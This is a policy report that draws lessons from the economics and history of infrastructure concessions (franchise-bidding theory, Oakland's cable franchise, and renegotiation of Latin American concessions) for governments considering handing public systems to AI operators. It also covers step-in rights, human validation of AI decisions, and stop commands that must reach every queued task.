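# Lessons from infrastructure concessions for handing public systems to AI operators

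## What concessions are and what an AI operator would be

A concession is a long contract under which a private firm, the operator, runs a public asset or service, such as a toll road, a water system or a railway, and earns its money from users or from the government. The government body that grants the contract, the public authority, remains answerable for the service. Lawyers and development banks usually treat concessions as a type of public-private partnership, or PPP. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) defines a PPP contract as a long-term agreement in which the private partner carries significant risk and management responsibility and its pay depends on its performance. Usage varies widely between countries. Brazil uses the word "concession" only for projects that users pay for in full, while Chile uses it for every PPP.

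Governments have signed concession contracts for decades, and many of the contracts have gone badly for them. Software can now choose the settings of pumps, traffic signals and circuit breakers, so a government could hire a firm to run a whole public system mainly through such software. Which contract terms, step-in rights and oversight powers would the government need first? Most of the evidence comes from roads, parking meters, water systems and railways run by people, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

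### From tender to handback

A state that wants a private firm to run its toll road typically starts with a tender. It decides how it will choose the firm, advertises the project, screens the bidders, compares their proposals and signs with the winner. The World Bank's *Managing PPP Transactions* recommends competition and says there are few good reasons to negotiate directly with a single firm. Direct talks are often no faster in practice, although speed is a common argument for them. The bidding also sets some of the main numbers in the contract, such as the tolls or the amount the government will pay.

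The parties then sign the contract, but the lenders do not release the money at once. The *Public-Private Partnership Toll Concessions Model Contract Guide* (Guiny, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Department of Transportation, separates "commercial close", when the parties sign, from "financial close", when they have met the lenders' conditions for releasing the funds. The winner normally sets up a new company solely to hold this contract. In countries with an established PPP market, debt typically covers 70% to 95% of the project's cost. If the project fails, shareholders lose their money first, but the lenders often have no claim on anything beyond the project's revenue. They therefore take a close interest in the contract, and several of its clauses exist mainly to reassure them.

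If the road already exists, the company pays the state a lump sum, sometimes with yearly payments on top, for the right to run it and keep the tolls. India's highway authority does this with roads it built with public money. The Australian state of Victoria leased the Port of Melbourne for 50 years and received A$9.7 billion, according to the World Bank's *Direct Contractual Agreements*. If the road does not exist yet, the company pays to build it and collects tolls once it opens.

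During the operating years, the company collects the tolls, pays its running costs and then its lenders, and passes what remains to its shareholders. Under the US Federal Highway Administration's *Model Public-Private Partnership Core Toll Concessions Contract Guide* (2014), the company has the right to set, collect and enforce tolls, but the state may limit its power to set prices and exempt police cars, ambulances and buses from tolls.

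Concession contracts generally specify results and leave the method to the operator. The authority might require a smooth road surface and a maximum clearance time after accidents. This freedom is one of the main attractions of concessions, because the operator can look for cheaper ways of working. Under many existing contracts, it also lets the operator hand more and more of its decisions to AI without a new tender, unless the contract requires the authority's consent.

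The authority monitors the operator's performance against the contract, reduces payments or imposes penalties when service falls short, and can end the contract after severe and persistent breaches. This takes skilled staff for the whole life of the contract, partly because PPP contracts are "necessarily incomplete", in the words of the World Bank's *Managing PPP Contracts*. Nobody can write rules in advance for every situation that may arise over the next 30 years.

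A concession ends with handback, when the operator returns the asset to the authority in an agreed condition. A firm with two years left has little reason of its own to resurface a road that the authority will soon have to maintain. Guiny and colleagues therefore describe a handback period covering the last years of the contract, with performance standards for the major parts of the asset, regular inspections, and a reserve account that holds money for repairs. In their model the operator carries out the inspections, so an authority that wants an independent inspection has to arrange its own.

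### Sale, lease, operating contract, service contract

Concessions are towards one end of a range of arrangements. The World Bank's *PPP Arrangements / Types of Public-Private Partnership Agreements* lists them from the restructuring of public utilities, through service contracts, which leave nearly everything with the government, to full divestiture (an outright sale).

| Arrangement | Owner of the asset | What the firm does | Usual length |
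|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | Public authority | One defined task, such as reading meters | Short |
| Operating contract | Public authority | Runs and maintains the system; the authority pays for major investment | Three to five years for a management contract, longer for some other kinds |
| Long lease or other concession | Public authority | Runs, maintains and invests, and usually collects the charges | 20 to 30 years for most; up to 99 for some US highways |
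| Outright sale | The firm | Everything, subject to law and regulation | No end date |

Singapore's metro runs under operating contracts. The Land Transport Authority owns the tracks, systems and trains. Private operators run and maintain them for a fee that takes fare income into account, and face penalties for poor service.

The difference between a long lease and other concessions is mostly legal. A lease gives the firm rights in the land on which the asset stands, whereas a concession in the narrow sense gives it only a contractual right to run the asset. The government keeps legal ownership in both cases. For the public, the length of the contract probably matters more than its legal label. A firm that invests a large sum at the start needs many years of revenue to recover it. According to the World Bank's *Concessions Build-Operate-Transfer (BOT) and Design-Build-Operate (DBO) Projects*,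 a typical concession lasts 25 to 30 years, long enough to pay off the major initial investments. An operating contract involves little private capital, so the authority can keep it short and change firms if it is unhappy.

Contracts also differ in who pays. Under user payment, drivers or water customers pay the operator directly, and the operator usually bears the risk that demand falls short of its forecast. Under government payment, the authority pays, either according to volume or through an availability payment, which depends on the asset being open and in the agreed condition, however many people use it. According to the World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide*, the two can be mixed, for example when a government tops up low fares for poorer users. A company that earns tolls therefore wants paying traffic, while one that receives availability payments wants the road open but has no financial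 stake in how many people drive on it. An operator that used AI would presumably set the software's objectives according to how it was paid.

### Five terms from the contracts

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier is so expensive that the supplier can worsen its terms without losing the contract. A city that has dismissed its own water engineers, for instance, may have to accept a price rise it would have refused when it still employed them.

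A renegotiation changes the main terms of a signed contract in a way the contract did not provide for. Replacing a toll formula in the sixth year is a renegotiation, but raising tolls each year under the agreed formula is not.

A compensation event is an act of the public authority that requires it, under the contract, to pay the operator. Guiny and colleagues use the term more widely, for listed events that delay the operator's work, raise its costs or reduce its revenue. Their examples include a competing road that the state builds nearby, which draws away the operator's traffic. New laws can have a similar effect. Where the contract protects the operator against such changes, the World Bank lists several ways to make up the loss, including a lump sum, higher tolls and a longer contract. The cost may therefore fall on users or on a later government.

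A step-in right allows the public authority, or the lenders, to take over operation temporarily without ending the contract. Authorities want it for emergencies, for threats to safety, the environment or national security, and for cases where the law requires them to keep a service going. The World Bank cautions that the right may be unsuitable where the authority has no relevant operating expertise and cannot find qualified contractors to help, which matters for any technically demanding system.

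A termination payment is what the public authority owes the operator or its lenders when the contract ends early. If the authority defaults or chooses to end the contract, market practice is to pay roughly what the operator would have had if the contract had run its full course, including the shareholders' forecast return. Authorities usually pay something even when the operator is at fault, because otherwise the government could end up with a finished road it had not paid for, and lenders would be reluctant to finance the project. In that case the payment usually covers some or all of the debt but not the shareholders' losses.

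### AI controllers and how much they decide

An AI controller is a learned or agent-based system that chooses the settings of physical equipment, such as the length of a green light, the speed of a pump or the position of a breaker. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, and an agent-based system uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Ordinary automation is older and follows rules that an engineer wrote and another engineer can read, such as starting a pump whenever the tank falls below a fixed level.

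Three degrees of delegation cover most of the range in how much a controller decides. In the first, the controller advises. It recommends a pumping schedule for the night, and a person at the control desk enters or ignores it. In the second, the controller acts under human supervision. It changes the pump speeds while a person watches and can stop it, or it waits for approval before certain steps. In the third, it acts alone. Nobody reviews a change before it takes effect, and staff learn of it afterwards from a log or an alarm.

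Water utilities offer current examples of the first two, at least as vendors and the trade press describe them. Water Online's *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance* describes a software platform that advises water utilities by combining operating data with their own know-how. The same vendor goes further in Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, presenting its agents as "autonomous coordinators" in an architecture that itself defines which critical decisions need human validation. Newton, in *Building The Augmented Operator*, wants utilities to train certified staff to supervise automation and question the output of models, and rejects replacing those staff. These sources are better evidence of what vendors offer and managers hear than of how much the software decides in routine operation.

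One system can work at several degrees of autonomy at once, acting alone on routine pump speeds and only advising on chemical doses. A contract that requires "human oversight" therefore needs to list the decisions it covers, and the list has to match what the software can physically do. Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges* describes a layer that a utility can put between the model and its operational systems to control what the model can reach. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* raises a further problem. An agent may have queued actions before a supervisor tells it to stop, and those actions can still go ahead unless the command reaches the queue.

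### Three ways to contract for AI

In the simplest arrangement, a public body buys an AI tool and keeps running the system with its own staff. This is close to a service contract or a software licence. If the tool works poorly, the utility can switch it off and return to its earlier methods, as long as its staff still remember them. This arrangement already exists. Charlotte Water, the public utility in Charlotte, North Carolina, has involved its employees in drawing up a framework for its own use of AI, and products such as Xylem Vue are aimed at utilities like it.

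A private utility can also use a vendor's AI. The government then has a contract or licence with the utility but usually has no contract with the vendor. Its rights to inspect records or demand changes apply only to the utility, unless the vendor's contract also includes them. This form almost certainly exists too, since vendors that sell to water operators have no obvious reason to refuse private ones.

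This report focuses on the last arrangement, in which a government hires a firm, called an AI operator, to run the whole system mainly through AI controllers. The firm could have a short operating contract or a concession of several decades, and the controllers could work alone or under close supervision. But any supervisors would be the firm's employees, and so would most of the people who understood how the system ran from day to day.

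None of the water products and programmes described above is an AI operator, because they all place AI inside a utility whose own staff stay in charge. An AI operator may already be under contract in traffic management or electricity, though. One could also emerge without anyone deciding on it, if a concession holder automated one task after another until its staff mostly monitored the system.

There is no long record of AI operators to study, so the evidence has to come from older concession contracts. The comparison is stronger where the problems seem to have come from the contract itself: a long term, an essential service, and a firm that comes to know more about the system than the government does. Chicago's 2008 lease of its parking meters had all of these features. The comparison is weaker where the problems depended on the asset. Any competent engineer can inspect a road surface, and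 it will be much the same next week, whereas an AI controller may behave differently after a single software update.

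## Why long franchise contracts go wrong: the theory, 1968 to 1997

Piped water is a natural monopoly because one firm can serve a town more cheaply than two, which would need duplicate pipes. Without a rival or supervision, a single firm could charge far more than its costs. In the twentieth century, Americans usually dealt with this through a public commission that controlled the firm's prices. In his 1968 article "Why Regulate Utilities?", the economist Harold Demsetz questioned whether the commission was necessary and proposed replacing it with a well-run auction.

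### Bidding in place of a regulator

Demsetz argued that although only one firm will lay a town's pipes, many can compete for the right to do so. If they do not collude, they will bid the price down close to cost before any of them has a monopoly. His example was car number plates. A state requires drivers to buy new plates every year, and a single factory can make them all most cheaply. Demsetz reasoned that if the state gives each year's contract to the firm that offers the lowest price per plate, that price will be barely above the cost of making one.

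The idea was more than a century old. In *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, Crocker and Masten (1996) quote the English reformer Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 called for "competition for the field" and imagined contractors offering to supply every house in London with fresh water for little more than two pence a week.

Demsetz's scheme requires firms to bid on the price they will charge users. If the government instead sells the franchise to whoever offers the largest lump sum, the winner pays the expected monopoly profit at the start and then recovers it by charging customers monopoly prices. Governments that lease out an existing road usually take a lump sum, so the auction does nothing to hold down tolls, and drivers depend on whatever limits the contract contains.

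Demsetz set aside what he called "irrelevant complications", including equipment that lasts for decades and uncertainty about the future, but he answered both briefly. A new supplier could take over the old one's distribution lines, and the parties to a long contract could renegotiate when circumstances changed, with penalty clauses to discourage abuse. In 1972 the legal scholar Richard Posner turned the theory into a policy proposal, urging cities to auction cable television franchises for short terms and give each new winner the option to buy the previous firm's plant at its original cost less depreciation.

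### What happens after the award

Two economists replied in 1976. Goldberg (1976), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, argued that many of the faults people blamed on regulation came from the regulated services themselves. A town and its water company need each other for decades, whatever the legal arrangement, and somebody has to adjust the price and the service during that time. Goldberg called such long-term collective relationships administered contracts and counted regulation as one.

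Williamson worked through the practical details in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) and developed the argument further in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He argued that because long contracts are incomplete, the parties have to bargain when something unforeseen happens. The operator knows its own costs much better than the city does, and each side has an incentive to present the figures in its own favour.

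A price that was fair at the start drifts away from the operator's costs over fifteen years, and tying it to a general price index corrects this only roughly. The city can pay the operator's actual costs instead, but then the operator has little reason to economise and the city needs auditors. Auditors and cost-based prices are much of what critics disliked about regulation.

Quality raises the same difficulty. Suppose three firms promise the same standard of service, but one plans to buy durable equipment, another to keep spare machines, and the third to employ a large maintenance crew. The city may be unable to tell in advance which plan will work. Once the winner is in place, it can keep to the letter of the contract and ignore its purpose when that is more profitable. To police this, the city needs tests, inspectors and a willingness to impose penalties. Political skill also becomes valuable,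 because a firm that is good at renegotiating can afford to bid lower than one that is only good at running the service.

When the contract expires and the city invites new bids, Demsetz's argument requires rivals who can compete with the incumbent on equal terms. Williamson doubted that there would be any, partly because of the physical plant. Suppose a network cost 100 to build, has a depreciated value of 60 and would fetch 5 as scrap. Posner's rule lets the new winner buy it for 60 but doesn't require it to pay that much, so it can open with an offer of 5. The price could fall anywhere between the two, and haggling and lawsuits are likely. The incumbent can also inflate the original cost, for example by buying equipment from its own subsidiary at a generous price or by booking ordinary labour as construction.

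The other part of the incumbent's advantage is its staff's knowledge, which neither Demsetz nor Posner had discussed. Experienced staff know the quirks of particular machines, have found their own ways to economize and understand each other's shorthand. A rival can try to hire them, but employees find it easier to trust an informal promise about job security from the managers they already work for, so an outsider has to put more in writing or pay more. By renewal, a contest among many firms has become something close to a negotiation with one, a change Williamson called the "fundamental transformation".

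Williamson accepted that bidders might foresee the advantage and offer a lower starting price to win it, as defenders of auctions can argue, but he thought this a poor substitute for later competition. Customers would pay less than cost in the early years and a high price afterwards, which would distort how much they use. The firm would also be gambling on what the city will allow at renewal.

American history gives him some support. Crocker and Masten summarise work by George Priest, who found that nineteenth-century cities bought gas, water, electricity and street railways through franchises much like those Demsetz proposed, usually for 20 to 30 years and sometimes for 50. The contracts limited prices and specified quality, but cities struggled to adapt and enforce them. Cities first wrote more detailed contracts, then looser ones that left prices to council committees or arbitrators. When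 states set up regulatory commissions in the early 1900s, the change was smaller than the commissions' critics later supposed.

### Oakland's cable franchise

Williamson's case study was Oakland, California. As Crocker and Masten recount it, the city invited bids in 1970 for the right to build and run a cable television system for 15 years. The firm offering the lowest monthly fee for basic service would win. The city and the winner would agree later on the price of the second tier of service and on yearly changes to the basic fee. A bidder could therefore win with a low basic fee and hope to make its money on the prices still to be agreed. In Williamson's analysis, judging bids on the basic fee alone led to misleading and possibly deceptive bids and to a defective award.

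Disputes over price, quality and timing followed. The contract set damages for delay, allowed termination if the operator missed its construction deadlines, and gave the city the right to acquire the system and pass it to another firm. The city did not make such a transfer. Having failed to discipline the operator, the city could either regulate it or put up with its monopoly power.

Williamson gave several reasons why public bodies seldom replace a franchise holder, and Oakland illustrates them. A city that cancelled over every lapse would scare off investors. Cancelling also invites lawsuits, and changing operators costs money even if the city wins. The officials who chose the firm have a personal stake in keeping it, because replacing it looks like publicly admitting a mistake. They tend to look for a compromise, and an operator that expects one can ask for better terms, if necessary by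 threatening bankruptcy.

Williamson acknowledged that Oakland had more trouble than most cities. He chose an extreme case because it made the mechanisms easy to see, and he drew only qualitative conclusions from it. The study is good evidence that an apparently strong termination clause can fail, but we cannot infer from it how often that happens.

### Quality that nobody wrote down

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) set out a simpler problem, which arises even if the operator never breaks its contract. They asked who has the power to decide matters the contract doesn't cover, which they called the residual control right. An owner has this right, as does a firm with a fixed-term franchise, so their model applies to concessions as well as outright sales.

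In the model, a manager runs a facility such as a prison and can put effort into cutting costs and into improving quality. Cutting costs also lowers quality in ways the contract does not cover, as when a prison hires cheaper guards. Both the manager and the government can see the results, but neither could prove them in court, so they cannot write them into an enforceable contract.

A private operator can cut costs without the government's permission, so it keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm. It must bargain with the government to be paid for improving quality, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for either kind of change, so the two sides bargain over the harm as well as the saving. But the government can replace a public manager and still get some of the value of the manager's ideas. Hart and colleagues use λ (lambda) for the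 share of that value the government would lose without the manager, from 0 if the manager is easily replaced to 1 if the manager is irreplaceable. The manager receives half of that share.

| | Share of cost savings counted | Share of the resulting harm counted | Share of quality improvements counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | All | All | All |
| Private operator | All | None | Half |
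| Public manager | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/2 |

Each manager works on a change until a little more effort would no longer be worth it to them. The private operator therefore puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into quality, while the public manager puts too little into both.

Suppose a water company's contract does not mention night repairs. Dismissing the night crew would save the operator 10 and take no effort, but longer interruptions would cost users 15. The manager could also spend effort worth 6 to develop a way to find leaks early, which would be worth 20 to users after running costs. The authority learns about the night crew only after it has gone.

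| | Dismisses the night crew? | Develops leak detection? | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private operator | Yes: 10 − 15 = −5 | Yes, since half of 20 exceeds 6: 20 − 6 = +14 | +9 |
| Public manager, λ = 0.5 | No, the government refuses | No, since a quarter of 20 is less than 6 | 0 |
| Public manager, λ = 1 | No, the government refuses | Yes, since half of 20 exceeds 6: +14 | +14 |

The private operator does real damage here, but it is still a better choice than a public manager with weak incentives. With the same figures, this remains true until the harm from losing the crew reaches 24. A public manager with strong incentives is better than the private operator.

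If the authority learns of the plan in time, it can pay the operator to keep the crew. Any payment between 10 and 15 leaves both sides better off, and splitting the gain equally means paying 12.50. Users keep their night repairs, but the operator earns more by threatening the cut than by making it, so it has a reason to look for similar cuts.

Hart and colleagues exclude changes this harmful from their basic model by assuming that further savings are always worth at least as much as the quality they destroy. Waste still occurs in the model because making savings takes effort. If a saving of 10 reduces quality for users by 7 and takes effort worth 5, a private operator will pursue it for a gain of 5, and society will lose 2.

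The same pattern holds in their general results, where private provision is always cheaper but its quality may be higher or lower. Private provision is clearly better when cutting costs does little harm, or when there is little to cut and public managers have weak incentives. Public provision is better when the harm from cutting costs nearly cancels the savings and either public managers are hard to replace or there is little scope for improving quality.

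The model assumes that public managers are replaceable, which *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes. The paper attributes their weak incentives to a lack of control rights and to governments that have rational reasons to be more lenient about their budgets. If so, a government with firmer budgets might get more out of its own managers without hiring a private firm.

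The basic model also assumes an honest and diligent government. Corruption biases the decision towards private contracts, because a firm will pay a larger bribe for a secure business than a manager will for a job the government can take away. Patronage biases it the other way, since politicians can more easily reward supporters with public jobs. Hart and colleagues add that a lazy politician may sign a bad private contract and fail to enforce it, and the contract then binds later governments.

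### Reputation, repeat bidding and short terms

Operators usually hope to win other contracts, which gives them a reason to perform well on the ones they have. Robin Prager and Mark Zupan looked for this effect in American cable television, and Crocker and Masten report their findings. Prager studied 92 Massachusetts communities that had awarded franchises between 1973 and 1981. Most awards attracted adequate competition, and winners did not systematically break their promises. In her later survey of 221 communities nationwide, satisfaction was higher in those served by firms with more than 20 systems, which had more reputation to lose. More surprisingly, it was also higher in communities that had awarded the franchise without competition.

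Zupan compared 59 renewed cable franchises with 66 new ones. If incumbents were exploiting their position, the renewals should have had worse terms for the cities. Only two of the six terms, channel capacity and the price of the leading pay service, differed significantly. He attributed the similarity to reputation, penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power and the possibility that a city might take over the service itself.

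His data also show that only seven of 3,516 cable communities had failed to renew with the existing operator, as Williamson might have predicted. The number could be that low because cities were satisfied or because they had no real alternative. Crocker and Masten also criticize this research for not comparing franchises with the same service under regulation. More than 20% of the communities in Prager's survey reported problems such as major disputes, construction delays or poor quality, but without that comparison it is hard to say whether this is a good or bad record. On balance, the cable studies suggest that Oakland was unusual, but they do not resolve the renewal problem, since incumbents almost never lost.

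In theory, repeated bidding can protect quality even when no court could verify it. *Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004) models a firm that holds an exclusive licence only until another firm offers to pay more for it. In the model, the constant threat of losing the licence, combined with regulatory oversight, produces efficient results as long as people can observe the quality. The threat works only if a challenger could actually take over and run the system, which Williamson doubted.

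Short contracts are also appealing because the parties need to plan only a few years ahead, and a firm that will soon have to bid again has a reason to cooperate. Williamson accepted both advantages but objected that they disappear if the incumbent always wins, and that infrastructure such as water mains lasts much longer than any short contract.

The most detailed counterexample to Oakland is a 30-year contract that London Underground, then a public body, signed in 1998. It hired Seeboard Powerlink to operate, maintain and renew its power network, which had nearly 1,500 km of cable. Littlechild (2001), in *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract*, found almost none of Oakland's problems. Qualified firms competed on the charge for keeping the network available, against a performance specification based on the Underground's existing standards and a full survey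 of the assets. Most of the power staff moved to the contractor, and the rest stayed to monitor it. The contractor also had to leave the network in a state that another company could take over.

Littlechild was writing about three years into the 30-year contract, so nobody had yet tested the handover terms. He also found that the contract took considerable resources to write and monitor, and that both sides expected to modify it repeatedly. Goldberg had made a similar point in 1976, that having a contract does not remove the need for somebody to administer it.

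### When delegation works

Three conditions for handing a public service to a private operator follow from this debate.

The authority must be able to measure quality. If the water contract had set a maximum time for night repairs, dismissing the crew would have been a breach, and the operator would have had to count the harm as a cost. The measure must cover what users care about, because an operator will tend to save on whatever is left out. The authority also needs people who can take and understand the measurements, as the Underground did. In Hart and colleagues' terms, good measurement reduces the harm that the contract doesn't cover, and the case for private operation is strongest when that harm is small.

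The authority still needs a credible alternative to the operator after the first award. Zupan found lower cable prices where more firms had competed for the franchise, but that competition happens once. At renewal, and in every earlier dispute, the operator's willingness to compromise depends on what the authority could do without it. The alternative can be another firm, or the government's own staff if it still employs people who could run the service. The operator's concern for its reputation also helps when it wants more contracts elsewhere, but it helps less when one contract is most of its business.

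A successor must be able to take over the assets at a reasonable price. Williamson thought franchise bidding might suit local airlines and perhaps postal delivery, because the government could own the terminals and post offices while the winning firm supplied aircraft or trucks that it could sell second-hand. Singapore's metro, where the state owns the tracks and trains, follows a similar logic. The successor also needs the previous operator's knowledge, including its records, its operating methods and enough of its experienced staff. With an AI operator, much of that knowledge might be in software and data that the firm regards as its own.

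A long concession makes the conditions harder to maintain, because over several decades rivals lose interest and the authority's own experts retire. A short operating contract makes them easier to maintain, but then the government has to raise the capital, and avoiding that expense is often why it wanted a concession. If the government signs when one of the conditions isn't met, it will need many of the staff and powers of a regulator.

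## Renegotiation in the first wave of concessions, 1985 to 2004

From the mid-1980s, Latin American governments used franchise bidding on a large scale. They could not afford the investment they needed in roads, ports, railways, power and water, so they signed long contracts with private operators, most of them after an auction. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, the World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch (2004) tabulated 942 of the contracts signed up to 2000, from 17 countries, with almost half in Mexico and Brazil. His count of renegotiations excludes scheduled tariff reviews.

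### How often, how soon and at whose request

| Sector | Contracts | Share renegotiated | Average time from award to renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 273 | 1.1% | – |
| Energy | 256 | 9.7% | – |
| Transport | 276 | 54.7% | 3.1 years |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 74.4% | 1.6 years |
| All | 942 | 30% | 2.2 years |

Governments mostly sold their telephone companies outright, so Guasch also gives the share of concessions renegotiated outside telecommunications, which is 41.5%. He attributes the low rates in telecommunications and energy to competition. If a power company threatened to abandon its contract, the government could usually buy from another one, but a city has only one water network.

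Most of the concessions had terms of 15 to 30 years, yet 60% of the renegotiations came within three years of the award and 85% within four. The data stop in 2000, which exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because they would miss a renegotiation in the tenth year of a contract signed in 1996. For the same reason, Guasch expected the share of renegotiated contracts to rise.

Operators requested 61% of the renegotiations, governments requested 26%, and the two sides jointly requested the rest. Under a price cap, which fixes the maximum tariff and leaves the operator to bear any rise in its costs, operators made 83% of the requests.

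The outcomes usually favoured the operator:

| Term of the contract | Better for the operator | Worse for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Investment duties | Later in 69% of cases, smaller in 62% | Earlier in 18% |
| Tariffs | Higher in 62% | Lower in 19% |
| Costs passed on to users automatically | More of them in 59% | – |
| Asset value used to work out the allowed profit | 46% | 22% |
| Length of the contract | Longer in 38% | – |
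| Annual fee to the government | 31% | 17% |

Renegotiation raised tariffs in 62% of cases and delayed investment in 69%, so in at least 31% of cases users paid more and waited longer for improvements.

Guasch found that, outside telecommunications, the parties renegotiated 46% of the contracts that governments had awarded by competitive bidding, but only 8% of those awarded through direct negotiation with a single firm. Guasch's explanation is that a firm in private talks can get generous terms at the start and has no reason to reopen them. A contract that nobody renegotiates may therefore still be bad for the public, and the higher rate for auctioned contracts is not necessarily evidence against auctions.

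### Bidding low and asking for more

A firm can win an auction by offering terms on which it would lose money, then ask for better ones. It expects to get them because, as Williamson predicted, the other bidders have gone and the government depends on it. Many Latin American contracts made this easier with a "financial equilibrium" clause, which entitled the operator to a fair return on its investment. The clause protects investors against unfair treatment, but a firm that bid too low can also invoke it, since its revenue really doesn't cover its costs.

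In *Infrastructure and Corruption*, the Chilean economist Eduardo Engel (2023) presents a model of how renegotiation affects the auction. Suppose a road is worth 150 to the public, and firm A can build it for 100 and firm B for 105. The lowest bidder wins and, for simplicity, receives the amount of the next-lowest bid. If the contract cannot be renegotiated, both firms bid their costs, so A wins and receives 105.

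Now suppose the parties can renegotiate over the difference between the road's value and the agreed price. Firm A, a builder with few political contacts, can obtain 20% of that difference, while Firm B, which is better connected, can obtain 40%.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building | 100 | 105 |
| Share of the remaining value it obtains later | 20% | 40% |
| Lowest bid at which it breaks even | 87.5 | 75 |

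Firm B wins with its bid of 75 and receives 87.5. It later obtains 40% of the remaining 62.5, which is 25, so the public pays 112.5 in all. This is 7.5 more than under a final contract, and the public has hired the less efficient builder.

If both firms could obtain 20%, the outcome would be much less harmful. Firm A would win, receive 93.75 at first and 11.25 later, and end up with the same 105 as under a final contract. In this model, low bids do damage mainly when some firms are better at renegotiating than others. They also mislead the public about the price, which matters when a government is deciding whether to build the road. *The company you keep*, a later paper on transport projects, applies the same reasoning to countries. In its account, countries that renegotiate readily attract firms that are less efficient and better at renegotiating, and so pay more for their infrastructure.

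When governments auctioned a concession for the highest payment, the equivalent of a low bid was an implausibly high one, as two of Guasch's cases show. In 1996 a consortium offered $1.5 billion for 80% of a Mexican railway line, three times the next bid. After its backers withdrew, the government let the consortium buy 55% for $700 million, about a third less per share, without reopening the auction or telling the other bidders. In 2001 a consortium that included the operator of Frankfurt's airport won the concession for Lima's airport. It promised the state 47% of gross revenue and more than $1 billion of investment, but soon asked for changes, and had both promises adjusted by the end of 2003.

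The province of Buenos Aires, by contrast, refused to renegotiate. In 1999 it awarded a water concession to Azurix, which had bid $277 million, according to Guasch, while the other three bids were $15 million, $10 million and $8 million. Azurix soon asked for new terms, did not get them, and gave up the concession in 2002. Guasch thought more governments should refuse, because each refusal makes the next low bid less attractive. Few did, and of the 2,485 private infrastructure projects that governments worldwide agreed between 1990 and 2001, only 48 were cancelled.

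The method of choosing the winner also seemed to matter. The parties renegotiated 60% of the contracts awarded to the firm offering the lowest tariff, but only 11% of those awarded to the firm offering the highest fee. A firm that wins on tariffs pays nothing at the start, so it loses little by threatening to leave. Guasch therefore recommended that governments set the tariffs first and then auction the concession for a fee. This conflicts with Demsetz, who wanted firms to compete on the price to users, and it protects users only if the government sets sensible tariffs. The raw percentages also overstate the evidence for Guasch's recommendation, because governments used the lowest-tariff rule mostly in sectors where renegotiation was common anyway, and the effect weakened when he analysed water and transport separately.

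Contracts that required the operator to invest a certain sum led to renegotiation in 70% of cases, against 18% for contracts that set performance targets. Disputes over what counts as investment are part of the reason. At Lima's airport, the operator said it had invested about $60 million, but the regulator accepted only $27 million.

### Shocks, or opportunism?

Renegotiation can also be a reasonable response to events. Operators in Latin America usually earned local currency and owed dollars, so a devaluation could ruin an efficient firm that had made an honest bid. Mexico devalued in 1994, Brazil in 1999 and Argentina in late 2001. Argentina's devaluation led the parties to renegotiate almost all the country's concessions. Guasch accepted that such adjustments were appropriate. The International Transport Forum's *Public Private Partnerships for Transport Infrastructure* also considers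 renegotiation useful after events that neither side could foresee or control, but concludes that it should be rare if the contract is well set up.

Guasch's statistics partly support both explanations. He estimated that a macroeconomic shock raised the probability of renegotiation by 10 to 15 percentage points, and that having a regulator in place when the government awarded the contract lowered it by 20 to 40 points. Shocks alone cannot easily explain why so many contracts changed in their first three years, or why tariffs went up three times as often as they went down.

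Later research on roads points to a different kind of opportunism, by governments. *Opening the black box of contract renegotiations* covers 61 of the 62 road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru. The parties renegotiated 50 of them, more than 540 times in total, and first changed each of the 50 within three years of signing. Governments asked for changes more often than firms did. The changes cost most when a government in its last year in office added new stretches of road or other works.

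*Soft Budgets and Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2009) had already explained why a government might do this. A minister who wants a new interchange before the election can ask the operator to build it now in return for a longer contract or payments from later governments, and the expense does not appear in the current budget. The operator has no reason to object, and may have bid low because it expected such additions. Their later review of the evidence, the Cato Institute's *Public-Private Partnerships*, reports that at least 60% of the extra spending fell on later governments in a sample of 59 highway contracts from the same three countries.

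Operators requested renegotiation most often in Guasch's figures, while governments did in the road study. Both findings may be right, since the samples differ in date and sector. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, which examines government-led renegotiation in 307 water and transport contracts, allows for changes that benefit both sides and for changes that only shift money between them.

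Bribery explains some of the worst cases. *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* (Campos, Engel and colleagues, 2021) draws on court documents and press reports about Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company that bribed officials across the region. Costs rose by 70.8% on average in projects where Odebrecht paid bribes and by 5.6% in those where it did not. In Peru, the cost of a highway on which the company was the only bidder rose from $263 million to $654 million over eight renegotiations. However, 60 of the 88 projects in the sample were ordinary public works, so governments cannot avoid the problem by avoiding concessions.

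Chile offers the most useful test of the two explanations. The Ministry of Public Works awarded 50 concessions between 1992 and 2005, and by 2006 it had renegotiated 47 of them. Since a 2010 change in the law, the government has had to put any additional works out to tender, and the existing operator cannot bid for them. An independent panel reviews disputes and renegotiations and gives a non-binding opinion within 30 days. The parties have followed the opinion at once in 40% of cases, and arbitrators have usually followed it in the rest.

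In Chile, renegotiations during highway construction added 26.1% to the initial investment before the reform and 0.7% afterwards, according to the Cato Institute article. Most of the early renegotiations were probably a matter of choice, since a new procedure could not have eliminated nearly all of them if most had been unavoidable responses to events. The comparison is imperfect because the later projects were different and the ministry had gained experience. *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* reports that Peru, Colombia and Mexico also tightened their rules between 2008 and 2012.

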